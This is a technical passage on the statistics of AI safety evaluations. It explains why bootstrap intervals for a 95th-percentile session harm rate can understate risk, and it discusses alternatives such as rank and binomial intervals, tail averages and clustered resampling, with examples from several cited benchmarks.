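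The choice of ten runs is a judgment about how much variation is tolerable. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them divides the standard deviation by 3.2, which still leaves between 1.6 and 4.7 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) instead bases the number of runs on the size of the difference the evaluator needs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement between two AI agents requires about 9 runs of each, and a one-point improvement requires 36. Each additional run helps even less when an evaluation already covers many test cases. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws subsets from up to 40 runs per case, the variance due to chance within cases is inversely proportional to the number of cases multiplied by the number of runs.

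None of these run counts applies to P95, because the mean uses every run, whereas the P95 of ten sessions depends only on the worst one.

### When the verdict is steadier than the number

A developer may care less about the exact P95 than about whether it meets a limit. The evaluator can then count the share of resamples that give the same verdict as the full data. If the rule is that P95 must not exceed some limit, the share depends only on how many of the 100 sessions lie above the limit:

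| Sessions above the limit | Verdict | Resamples with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | 100% |
| 2 | pass | 98.5% |
| 4 | pass | 78.8% |
| 5 | pass | 61.6% |
| 6 | fail | 55.9% |
| 8 | fail | 82.0% |
| 10 | fail | 94.2% |
| 11 | fail | 97.0% |

At least 95% of resamples agree on whether a model passes only when at most two sessions, or at least eleven, are above the limit. Model B fails a limit of 10% in 82% of resamples. It passes a limit of 50% in only 62% and a limit of 85% in more than 99.9%, although its P95 is equally uncertain in all three cases.

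Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, a study of vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They gave six policies empty, meaningless or impossible instructions in a simulated kitchen, with 200 starting positions for each condition, and recorded whether the robot stayed still. They judged each hypothesis by fixed rules, such as requiring the robot to stay still in at least 90% of episodes. For some of these judgments, they measured stability as the share of 10,000 resamples in which the rule gave the same answer.

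The judgment that a safeguard had failed on one policy, π0.5, recurred in almost every resample. A second judgment, about a policy the researchers had trained to hold still when it had no task, recurred in only 77.1% of resamples. That policy's robot stayed still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, depending on the instruction. Reporting the recurrence rate with each judgment lets readers see how stable it is. Jang and colleagues also found that resampling is uninformative when an outcome occurs in none or all of the 200 episodes, because every resample gives the same rate. In those cases they used a Wilson interval instead, a standard formula for proportions, which runs from 0% to 1.9% when the count is zero.

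### Rankings and the limits of a stable result

Bootstrap resampling can also test whether a ranking of models is stable. Model B's P95 is 50% and Model C's is 0%. If the evaluator resamples the two models separately, Model B has the higher P95 in 51% of resamples, Model C has the higher P95 in 38%, and they tie at 0% in the remaining 11%. The data therefore give only weak support for ranking Model C as safer.

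*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that a ranking can change from one sample to another yet be stable when results are averaged over several samples. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits and that are adjusted using a sample of text. The comparison covered four models and two benchmarks, with five different text samples for each of the eight combinations. In five combinations, GPTQ did better with at least one text sample and AWQ did better with another. Singh then resampled the text samples and the test questions together and checked whether the average over five samples kept the same winner. In six of the eight combinations, the winner changed in fewer than 5% of resamples. Three combinations belong to both groups, so their winner depended on which single text sample was used but rarely changed when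 results were averaged over five.

Singh warns against concluding that five samples are enough. The low rates limit how much the observed average moves under resampling, but five samples show little about how much results would vary across other samples. Five items can be redrawn in only 126 distinct combinations, all made from the same five results. A tail percentile has the same weakness, because only about five of 100 sessions fall above the 95th percentile. A stable resampled P95 means that the reported figure does not depend on a few of the observed sessions, but resampling cannot establish whether the observed sessions represent the model's worst behaviour.

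### Comparing models on the same scenarios

A comparison of two models is more precise when both are tested on the same scenarios. The evaluator then resamples the scenarios, keeping both models' results for each one together. If a difficult scenario appears three times in a resample, it counts three times for both models, so much of its effect on the difference between them cancels out.

Suppose a developer modifies Model B to make Model D, and runs both on the same 100 scenarios. Model D's harm rate is ten points lower than Model B's in each of the eight scenarios where Model B produced harm, and zero in the rest. Model D's P95 is 40%. If the developer resamples the scenarios separately for each model, the 95% intervals for P95 are 0% to 80% for Model B and 0% to 70% for Model D, and Model D has the higher P95 in 32% of cases. If each resample uses the same scenarios for both models, Model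 D never has the higher P95. Its P95 is ten points lower in 82% of these paired resamples, and both P95s are 0% in the other 18%.

The rank interval of the previous section has no counterpart for the difference between two populations' percentiles. *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) describes this as an important limitation, which arises because the interval links ranked observations to the percentile of only one population. Comparing populations is therefore the strongest reason to resample.

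Even the paired interval for Model D runs from zero to ten points, so a strict evaluator could not call the improvement established. But the difference in the tail average, the mean of the five worst sessions, has a 95% interval of six to ten points, which excludes zero.

### Whether a tail average is more stable

The tail average also varies less than P95 for the models taken one at a time. These are the bootstrap standard errors with 100 sessions:

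| Model | P95 | Tail average, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 25 points | 13 points |
| Model C | 49 points | 24 points |

The gap between neighbouring harm rates explains this. If one of Model C's five harmful sessions had been harmless, its tail average would have fallen from 100% to 80%. If one harmless session had been fully harmful instead, its P95 would have risen from 0% to 100%.

With a smooth distribution the advantage disappears. For large n, the variance of the tail average is approximately

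(v + 0.95(T − Q)²) / (0.05n)

where T is the tail average, Q is P95, and v is the variance of harm rates among the worst 5% of sessions. For normally distributed harm rates, the tail average needs about 36% more sessions than P95 for the same standard error, and for an exponential distribution it needs about twice as many. The term v explains the difference, because a few extreme values can make it very large. Harm rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits v. A severity score with no practical upper limit offers no such protection.

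The tail average is usually steadier than P95 when the data contain many harmless sessions and a few very bad ones, but P95 is steadier when severity scores have a long, smooth tail.

### SHARP

The most complete published example of these methods, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), uses a tail average. It compared eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, such as questions that might elicit stereotypes. Each model gave one response to each prompt. Three AI judges, who did not know which model had written a response, scored it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. For each category, *SHARP* combined the three judges' scores into one number between 0 and 1, giving extra weight to the most severe score.

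They then turned the four numbers, h₁ to h₄, into one risk score for the response:

L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A tiny constant inside each logarithm keeps the score finite. A response with 0.5 on all four scales has a risk score of 2.8, and one with 0.9 on a single scale and zero on the others has a score of 2.3. The logarithm spreads out severe responses that would be squeezed together just below 1 on a probability scale. Abhishek and colleagues stress that the scores are for comparing models and do not estimate how often harm occurs in real use.

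Their main statistic is the tail average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts per model. For uncertainty they redrew the 901 prompts 10,000 times and applied each redraw to all eleven models. Six of the results are:

| Model | Mean risk score | Tail average | 95% interval for the tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
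| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The interval for Llama 3.1 405B is five times as wide as the one for gpt-oss-120b, although both use the same prompts. The logarithm is a likely cause, because a response that the judges score close to 1 on any scale can add as much as 13.8 to L. A few such responses can therefore move the average of 45 considerably.

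The researchers compared all 55 pairs of the eleven models and called a pair separable if the 95% interval for the difference between its tail averages excluded zero. Of these pairs, 44 were separable. DeepSeek-Chat and gpt-oss-120b were not, because their difference of 0.45 had an interval from −0.23 to 1.25. The two Llama models, which had the highest tail averages, were not separable either. A test on the risk scores of all prompts, rather than the worst 5%, separated 48 pairs, so a few pairs of models differ detectably overall but not in the tail.

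The separate 95% intervals overlap for 14 of the 55 pairs of models, but the paired comparison left only 11 undecided, so it separated at least three pairs with overlapping intervals. Abhishek and colleagues say that overlap is not a valid test of equality, but elsewhere in the paper they use it to sort models into risk tiers. Prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in risk scores and models for 14%, and comparing models prompt by prompt helps most in this situation.

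The researchers also checked whether the choice of the worst 5% affected the ranking by recomputing the tail average for the worst 10% and the worst 2.5% of prompts. In both cases, Kendall's rank correlation with the original order was 0.964, which means that one of the 55 pairs among the eleven models changed order. Leaving out one judge at a time reversed at most three pairs.

The mean and the tail average both rank gpt-oss-120b seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth, although the paper presents the pair as a "decision flip", a case where the two statistics lead to different choices. The difference between their tail averages is also among those that were not distinguishable from zero in the bootstrap. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a better example because Claude has the slightly lower mean and Gemini has the lower tail average, but their tail intervals overlap.

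These results show stability only under resampling of the 901 prompts. Because each prompt has one response, the resamples cannot show how a second response would have differed. They also cannot show the effect of shifting to a different kind of prompt. Abhishek and colleagues list both limitations.

### Percentiles and sessions in other evaluations

SHARP resamples a tail average of single responses, whereas a session-level P95 is a percentile computed over conversations. Other evaluations cover percentiles and conversations, but separately.

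*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a training method meant to reduce a model's worst responses. The researchers had a model answer 700 harmful prompts and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was harmful. They report the share of answers whose probability was above a cut-off, along with several percentiles of that probability, including the 90th, 95th and 99th. The 95th percentile is the 665th smallest value, and the binomial formula gives it a bootstrap interval from roughly the 650th to the 675th. The interval for the 99th percentile runs from the 15th-worst answer to the 4th-worst, so that figure depends on about a dozen answers.

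*TAF-MED* (2026) tests whole conversations. A simulated user says they intend to treat themselves and asks for medical guidance over three turns, and the conversation counts as unsafe if any reply is unsafe. The study compared eight models and resampled the scenarios 5,000 times, keeping each scenario's three turns and all eight models' conversations together. It used these resamples to calculate intervals for the unsafe rates and to check how often two models switched order across the 28 possible pairs. Recording the number of unsafe replies in each conversation would let the same resamples test the stability of a P95. But with three replies, a conversation's harm rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a single conversation could move P95 by a third of the scale.

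## When a stable bootstrap result is wrong

A bootstrap resample contains only sessions that the evaluator has already run. If one session in 50 goes catastrophically wrong, 13% of evaluations with 100 sessions will contain no catastrophe, and neither will any of their resamples. Moon (2026) notes in *The Price of Thinking* that the bootstrap "cannot create an event that no observed item contains". Moon compared the cost and accuracy of language models on 30 competition mathematics problems, and resampled the problems to get most of the intervals. For a model that answered all 30 correctly, resampling would have given an accuracy interval of 100% to 100%, but Moon reported the exact binomial interval, 88.4% to 100%.

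### The worst session

The problem is most severe for the maximum. A resample of 100 sessions includes the worst observed session with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and its maximum then equals the observed maximum. In the other 37% of resamples, the maximum is usually lower and never higher. For Model B, whose worst session had a harm rate of 90%, the 95% bootstrap interval for the maximum runs from 70% to 90%. But a second evaluation of an unchanged model can have about an even chance of a higher maximum.

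Adding more sessions to the evaluation does not help, because the 63% barely depends on the number of sessions. *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981) proves that the bootstrap works in large samples for many statistics, including percentiles under suitable conditions, and gives counter-examples where it fails. *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data* (Jentsch and Leucht, 2016) describes the maximum as the most prominent example of bootstrap failure.

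P95 is not the maximum, but with 100 sessions it is only five ranks below it.

### How often the interval contains the true P95

The 95% bootstrap interval for P95 in the running example runs from the 89th to the 98th smallest harm rate. The number of sessions above the true P95 is binomial with a mean of five. The interval contains the true P95 only when that number is between three and eleven, so its real coverage is 88%. In nearly 12% of evaluations, two or fewer sessions are above the true P95, and the whole interval is too low. It is too high in only 0.4%.

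When a stable bootstrap result is wrong, it almost always understates the harm. An evaluation that happens to contain few bad sessions gives a lower estimate, and that estimate also varies less between resamples because there are few bad sessions to redraw. If two sessions are above the true P95, the number of them in a resample has a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 2.7 if eight are above it.

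The same calculation works for other percentiles and sample sizes:

| Percentile | Sessions | Ranks of the 95% bootstrap interval | Real coverage | Whole interval too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P95 | 100 | 89 to 98 | 88% | 12% |
| P95 | 1,000 | 935 to 962 | 94% | 4% |
| P99 | 100 | 95 to 100 | 63% | 37% |
| P99 | 1,000 | 982 to 995 | 93% | 7% |

These figures assume that no harm rates are tied. Ties can raise the coverage but not lower it.

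The third row is a warning about minimum sample sizes. Before collecting data, Moon decided to report a 95th percentile (P95) only with at least 20 independent items, an average of the worst 10% only with 50, and a 99th percentile only with 100. The study's 30 problems met only the first requirement, so Moon reported neither of the other two measures, although software would have calculated both. Setting such a rule in advance is good practice, but these thresholds are low. With 20 items, a 95% bootstrap interval for P95 would contain the true value only 64% of the time.

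Some software also offers a "basic" bootstrap interval, which reflects the usual interval around the estimate. If the usual interval extends 30 points above the estimate, the basic one extends 30 points below it. For Model B, this turns 0% to 80% into 20% to 100%. For Model C, which has five sessions with only harmful outputs and 95 with none, it gives −100% to 0%, which includes impossible negative values. Falk and Kaufmann (1991), in *Coverage Probabilities of Bootstrap-Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, found that the usual interval has the same length as the basic one but higher coverage, and that its coverage does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

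### When most sessions are harmless

Safe models often produce harm in very few sessions, and then the bootstrap interval can shrink to a single point. Suppose two of 100 sessions are harmful, so P95 is 0%. A resample has a positive P95 only if it draws those two sessions at least six times between them, which happens in 1.5% of resamples. A 95% interval leaves out the top and bottom 2.5% of resamples, so it runs from 0% to 0%.

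The exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of harmful sessions runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. If the true share is above 5%, the true P95 is positive, and it could be very high. If 6% of the model's sessions were harmful, about one evaluation in 18 would still find two or fewer harmful sessions.

| Harmful sessions in 100 | Resamples with P95 above 0% | Upper end of the bootstrap interval | Exact 95% interval for the share of harmful sessions |
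|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 3 | 8% | lowest harmful rate | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 4 | 21% | second-lowest harmful rate | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| 5 | 38% | third-lowest harmful rate | 1.6% to 11.3% |

The bootstrap column changes abruptly between two and three harmful sessions. If every harmful session had a harm rate of 60%, a third one would move the upper end of the bootstrap interval from 0% to 60%, but the upper end of the exact interval only from 7.0% to 8.5%. With four harmful sessions, the reported P95 is still 0%, but about a fifth of the resamples have a positive P95. The standard deviation of the resampled P95 therefore grows as harmful sessions are added, and an evaluator who looked only at that number might think the estimate was most reliable when it was smallest.

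This also affects the verdict test in the previous section. The share of resamples that agree on a verdict is not the probability that the verdict is correct. When two sessions are above a developer's limit, 98.5% of resamples agree that the model passes. But a model that should fail, because its true share of sessions above the limit is just over 5%, would still produce two or fewer such sessions in nearly 12% of evaluations.

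### Ties and coarse harm rates

Ties are not a problem when the percentile lies well inside a large group of equal rates. If 99% of a model's sessions contain no harm, the sample P95 will almost always be 0%, which is correct. Ties become a problem when the boundary between two possible rates is close to the 95% point.

Jentsch and Leucht study the extreme case, in which the boundary between harmless and harmful sessions falls exactly at the percentile being estimated. For P95, that means exactly 5% of sessions are harmful, so the true P95 is 0%. The sample P95 is positive whenever more than 5% of the observed sessions are harmful. As the number of sessions grows, the chance of this approaches one half instead of zero, so even a very large evaluation would give the correct P95 only about half the time.

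An accurate bootstrap would put about half of the resampled P95 values at 0%, but the actual share depends on how many harmful sessions the evaluation happened to find. With 1,000 sessions and a true harmful rate of 5%, the expected number is 50. If the evaluation finds 43, the P95 is 0% in 88% of resamples. If it finds 57, the P95 is 0% in only 19%. Both counts are about one standard deviation from 50, so the same model could easily produce either. Jentsch and Leucht prove that, for the median of fair coin flips, the share of resamples at the lower value does not converge as the sample grows. In the limit, it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to other percentiles of discrete data.

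Much the same problem arises for any true harmful share between roughly 3% and 7%, not only at exactly 5%, because with 100 sessions the standard deviation of the observed share is about two percentage points. The resulting errors are larger when rates are coarse, because neighbouring possible rates are further apart.

### Slow convergence for smooth distributions

Even without ties, the bootstrap is slower to become accurate for a percentile than for a mean. *Variance Estimation for Sample Quantiles Using the m Out of n Bootstrap* (Cheung and Lee, 2005) restates a result from *Exact convergence rate of bootstrap quantile variance estimator* (Martin and Hall, 1988) that the relative error of the bootstrap variance of a percentile shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). Halving that error therefore takes 16 times as many sessions, compared with four times as many at the more common rate of n^(−1/2).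 Like the variance formula, the bootstrap depends on the few observations near the percentile.

In one set of simulations, Cheung and Lee used the bootstrap to estimate the variance of the 90th percentile in samples from a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a long upper tail. With 50 observations, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the bootstrap variance was about 1.8, larger than the variance itself, which is about 1.3 by the large-sample formula. With 200 observations, the error was still about two-thirds of the variance. P95 lies further into the tail, where observations are sparser.

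Coverage also improves slowly as the sample size n grows. For means, the gap between the nominal and real coverage of a two-sided bootstrap interval normally shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For percentiles, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, according to *A note on the accuracy of bootstrap percentile method confidence intervals*. The note also shows that the bootstrap interval for a percentile is equivalent to a classical sign test, which counts observations on either side of a value. This explains why a binomial formula can replace the resampling. A second layer of resampling, often used to correct the coverage of bootstrap intervals, cannot improve coverage for percentiles, the note shows. Building a normal interval from the bootstrap standard error doesn't help either. *On the error incurred using the bootstrap variance estimate* (Hall and Martin, 1991) reports a coverage error of the same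 order for that method.

### Intervals from ranks

For P95 itself, the simplest remedy is the order-statistic interval described earlier, which runs from the 90th to the 99th smallest rate. Its ends are only one rank above those of the bootstrap interval, but this raises the coverage from 88% to 95%. It can also make the interval much wider. With two harmful sessions in 100, the upper end moves from 0% to the lower of the two sessions' harm rates.

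Ho and Lee (2005), in *Iterated smoothed bootstrap confidence intervals for population quantiles*, point out that any interval built directly on ranked observations has a coverage error of order 1/√n, because ranks are whole numbers. For rank intervals, this means only that the coverage cannot be set to exactly 95%. The evaluator can choose ranks that keep it above 95%, which makes the interval somewhat wider.

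Interpolating between neighbouring ranks brings a confidence interval's coverage closer to the nominal level. *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (2016) provides an R package, quantileCI, for two such methods and reports very good coverage in a small simulation. Interpolation assumes the distribution is reasonably smooth between the two observations. If one is 0% and the other 60%, the interval's endpoint depends on an assumption about unobserved sessions.

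### Smoothing the bootstrap

The smoothed bootstrap adds a small random amount to each harm rate it draws, so resampled values can fall between the observed ones. This amounts to resampling from a smooth curve fitted to the data. The evaluator has to choose the typical size of the added noise, called the bandwidth.

The smoothed bootstrap works well when the true distribution is smooth. In Cheung and Lee's chi-squared simulation with 50 observations, the best bandwidth reduced the mean squared error of the variance estimate from 3.4 to 0.47. But the best bandwidth differed greatly between percentiles, and nobody knows it in a real evaluation. In another simulation, with 200 observations and a density that had a sharp peak at the median, a large bandwidth made the estimate much worse than the ordinary bootstrap's.

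Ho and Lee show that with smoothing alone, the coverage error of a bootstrap interval is still of order n^(−1/2). A second layer of smoothed resampling reduces the error to n^(−2/3) if the two layers use suitable, different bandwidths. Dividing by an estimated standard error before resampling reduces it further, to n^(−5/6), and a second layer then reduces it to about 1/n. But these last intervals are often too long and vary a great deal between samples.

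Session harm rates badly violate the smoothness assumption. Every session of Model A has a harm rate of 5%, so its P95 is 5%, but adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of two points would raise the smoothed P95 to 8.3%. For harmless sessions, the same noise would make half of the rates negative. Smoothing also does little to overcome the basic limit, because a resampled session can be worse than the worst observed one only by about the bandwidth.

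### Drawing fewer than n sessions

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m sessions instead of n, where m grows with n but shrinks as a fraction of it. With 22 draws from 100 sessions, the worst observed session appears in only 20% of resamples, so it is the resampled maximum much less often than in the ordinary bootstrap. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet report that the m-out-of-n bootstrap works in all the known realistic cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails, but is less efficient where the ordinary bootstrap works.

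Jentsch and Leucht prove that the m-out-of-n bootstrap correctly reproduces the distribution of a sample percentile for tied data. As a rule of thumb they suggest m = n^(2/3), which gives 22 for 100 sessions. One of their simulated distributions was binomial with 20 trials, much like the number of harmful outputs in a session of 20, although they estimated its median and not its P95. Their 95% confidence sets contained the true median 88% of the time with 100 observations and 99% with 500. The procedure chooses at random between a larger and a smaller set to bring the coverage to 95% in large samples, so two evaluators with identical data can report different results.

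For smooth data, the evaluator estimates a variance from the smaller resamples and multiplies it by m/n, which assumes that variance is inversely proportional to sample size. In the same chi-squared simulation, Cheung and Lee reduced the mean squared error from 3.4 to 0.60 with the best m, but only to 1.4 when an algorithm chose m from the data.

They also found that accuracy deteriorates when the resample size m is very small. For the 90th percentile, m has to exceed 10, because in smaller resamples the percentile is just the maximum. For P95 it has to exceed 20 for the same reason, so the rule-of-thumb value of 22 is only just large enough. For Model B, 22 draws give a rescaled standard error of about 15 points, compared with 25 from the ordinary bootstrap. The smaller figure is not necessarily better, because the rescaling assumes a smooth density around P95 and Model B has large gaps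 there.

### Averaging over ranks

The sample P95 jumps because it depends on a single session. The Harrell–Davis estimator (1982) instead takes a weighted average of all the sorted rates. The weight on rank i is the probability that a beta distribution with parameters (n + 1)p and (n + 1)(1 − p) assigns to the interval from (i − 1)/n to i/n. For P95 and 100 sessions, the parameters are 95.95 and 5.05, so most of the weight falls on roughly the top ten sessions.

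Mid-percentiles are another alternative, designed for ties. They count only half of the sessions tied at a value as lying below it, and interpolate between the resulting points. *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions* shows that this definition restores much of the usual large-sample theory for discrete data. The three estimates of P95 can differ enormously:

| Data | 95th smallest rate | Harrell–Davis | Mid-percentile |
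|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| Model C | 0% | 55% | 95% |
| Two sessions at 60%, the rest harmless | 0% | 3% | 55% |

Harrell–Davis is the steadier of the first two. One more fully harmful session would raise Model C's P95 from 0% to 100%, but its Harrell–Davis estimate only from 55% to 72%. However, no session of Model C has a harm rate near 55%. The figure mainly reflects uncertainty about whether P95 is 0% or 100%, and a reader could easily mistake it for the harm rate of a typical bad session. Evaluators also still need an interval for the estimate, and they usually get one by bootstrapping, which again uses only the observed sessions.

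The mid-percentile is a poor choice for mostly harmless data. In the last row it is 55% even though 98 of the 100 sessions contain no harm, because it interpolates linearly between 0% and 60%. In theory it estimates the population mid-percentile reliably, but that is a different quantity from the P95 the evaluator set out to report.

### Reporting a share above a limit

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by fixing a harm limit in advance and reporting the share of sessions that exceed it, with an exact binomial interval. With a limit of 50%, five of Model B's sessions exceed it, so the share is 5%, with an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. The true P95 is above 50% if the true share is above 5%, and we cannot tell from these data whether it is.

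This method works for any shape of distribution, including one with gaps or ties, but it requires independent sessions and a limit chosen before anyone sees the results. It also discards information about how far sessions exceed the limit. Reporting shares at several limits recovers some of that information but raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong.

Requiring 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of sessions exceed the limit is a stricter release rule than requiring bootstrap resamples to agree. An evaluation of 100 sessions meets this requirement only if at most one session exceeds the limit. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share of sessions above the limit is 4.7% with one such session and 6.2% with two.

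In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods of computing intervals for a share on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis of the familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an average. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, with 10,000 resamples each, also fell short of their nominal coverage. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend both.

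The 92.5% is an average over all possible rates, but harmful behaviour is usually rare. If 2% of sessions exceed a limit, the interval based on the theorem covers the true share in only about 87% of evaluations with 100 sessions. Most of the failures come from evaluations that find no session over the limit, where both this interval and the bootstrap interval contain only zero.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too conservative, meaning wider than necessary. For two sessions out of 100, the upper limit is 7.0% with either Clopper–Pearson or Wilson. Clopper–Pearson is better for a safety claim because its coverage never falls below the nominal level, while Wilson's can at some true rates.

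They also tested the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that is not a simple average, and the bootstrap again gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. They did not test percentiles or tail averages, but the F1 result is a reason for caution where the bootstrap remains the practical choice, such as for a tail average or the difference between two models' P95s. With 100 sessions, a 95% bootstrap interval for either of these is probably too narrow, especially if only a handful of sessions contain any harm.

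## Sessions that are not independent

The intervals in the previous sections assume that every session is an independent draw. Many evaluations break this assumption by reusing prompts, scenarios or simulated users. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the risks of chatbots that remember facts about their users, and ran each of its 400 risk prompts three times. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran robot-control models for 500 episodes under each test condition, covering only ten tasks.

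Sessions that share a source of variation form a cluster. If one simulated user is unusually persistent, all of that user's sessions tend to produce more harmful outputs. A second session with the same user therefore adds less information than a session with a new user.

### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has n sessions in clusters of m. Let ρ be the correlation between the harm rates of two sessions from the same cluster, which is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The variance of the mean harm rate is then larger than it would be for independent sessions by a factor called the design effect:

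1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 accounts for a session's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ accounts for its correlation with the other m − 1 sessions in its cluster. The effective number of sessions is n divided by the design effect.

If the 100 sessions in the running example come from 20 simulated users with five sessions each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 sessions then provide as much information about the mean as about 33 independent ones. Adding sessions with the same users would help little, because the effective number of sessions cannot exceed the number of users divided by ρ, which is 40 here.

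Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions of a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population. The clustered standard error (SE) of the mean score comes from

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. When questions in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. The formula doesn't require equal clusters or a separate estimate of ρ.

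Miller applied it to results from Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so its 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so 2,500 questions gave as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. The precision lost by reusing material varies this much between benchmarks, so an evaluator has to measure it.

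### The correlation that matters for a percentile

The uncertainty of P95 depends on how many sessions have harm rates above the true P95. The relevant ρ is therefore the correlation between whether one session exceeds that threshold and whether another session in the same cluster does. This can be very different from the correlation between the harm rates themselves.

If harm rates followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 within clusters, the within-cluster correlation in whether sessions exceed P95 would be only 0.20. The 100 sessions would then be equivalent to about 55 independent sessions for estimating P95, compared with 33 for estimating the mean.

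But harm can also come from a few kinds of user. Suppose one user in 20 produces a harm rate of 55% in every session, while each session with anyone else is equally likely to have a rate of 0%, 5%, 10%, and so on up to 50%. The correlation between harm rates in sessions with the same user is about 0.15, so 100 sessions are worth 62 independent ones for estimating the mean. The true P95 is 50%, and whether a session exceeds it depends entirely on the user. The correlation for P95 is therefore 1, and the 100 sessions are worth 20 independent ones.

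Clustering also reduces the coverage of the rank interval from the 90th to the 99th smallest rate. With 20 users and five sessions each, coverage falls from 95% to 57% if each user's sessions are either all above the threshold or all below it. It is about 71% if exceeding the threshold has a correlation of 0.5 between sessions from the same user, and users' chances of exceeding it follow a beta distribution. Most of the intervals that miss the true percentile are too low.

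### Three ways to resample

The eight harmful sessions of Model B can illustrate the choice of bootstrap. Suppose its 100 sessions came from 20 simulated users, and two of those users produced all the harm:

| Simulated user | Harm rates in five sessions |
|---|---|
| User 1 | 60%, 70%, 80%, 80%, 90% |
| User 2 | 0%, 0%, 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Users 3 to 20 | 0% in every session |

The evaluator can redraw 100 sessions and ignore the users, as in the basic bootstrap. A cluster bootstrap redraws 20 users and keeps all five sessions of each. A hierarchical bootstrap redraws 20 users and then redraws five sessions from each of them. The exact results are:

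| What the evaluator redraws | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of P95 | Resamples with a P95 of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions alone | 1.8 points | 25 points | 18% |
| Whole users | 3.8 points | 33 points | 39% |
| Users, then sessions within them | 3.9 points | 32 points | 42% |

Redrawing sessions alone shows how much the results would vary if every session had a new, independently chosen user, which is not how the evaluation was run. Redrawing whole users shows how much the results would vary with 20 new users from the same population and five sessions with each. The hierarchical bootstrap is meant to measure the same variation, but it adds a second round of random sampling within each user.

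The 95% interval for P95 is 0% to 80% under all three schemes, but how often Model B fails a limit of 10% depends on the scheme. It fails in 82% of resamples when the evaluator redraws sessions and in 61% when the evaluator redraws users. The second figure is lower because all five sessions above 50% came from User 1, and a resample of users leaves User 1 out 36% of the time.

Clustering also makes the share of sessions above 50% less certain. The ordinary standard error of that share is 2.2 points, and the clustered one, from Miller's formula, is 4.9.

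### A test of the schemes for mean accuracy

The job-search company Indeed compared bootstrap schemes by simulation in July 2026. The simulated model sorted inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. Each trial had up to 400 inputs and up to five runs per input, and for every setting Indeed counted how often the 95% intervals from 2,000 trials contained the true accuracy. These are the results for 200 inputs with five runs each:

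| Scheme | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs with all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then runs within them | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Most common answer of the five runs | 0% | 8.9 points |

The hierarchical intervals are too wide because the observed runs already vary by chance, and redrawing them counts that variation roughly twice. The last scheme fails because it estimates the accuracy of the most common of several answers, which is higher than the 70% accuracy of a single answer. An evaluator who kept only the worst of each user's five sessions would make a similar mistake, because the P95 of those sessions is higher than the P95 of ordinary ones.

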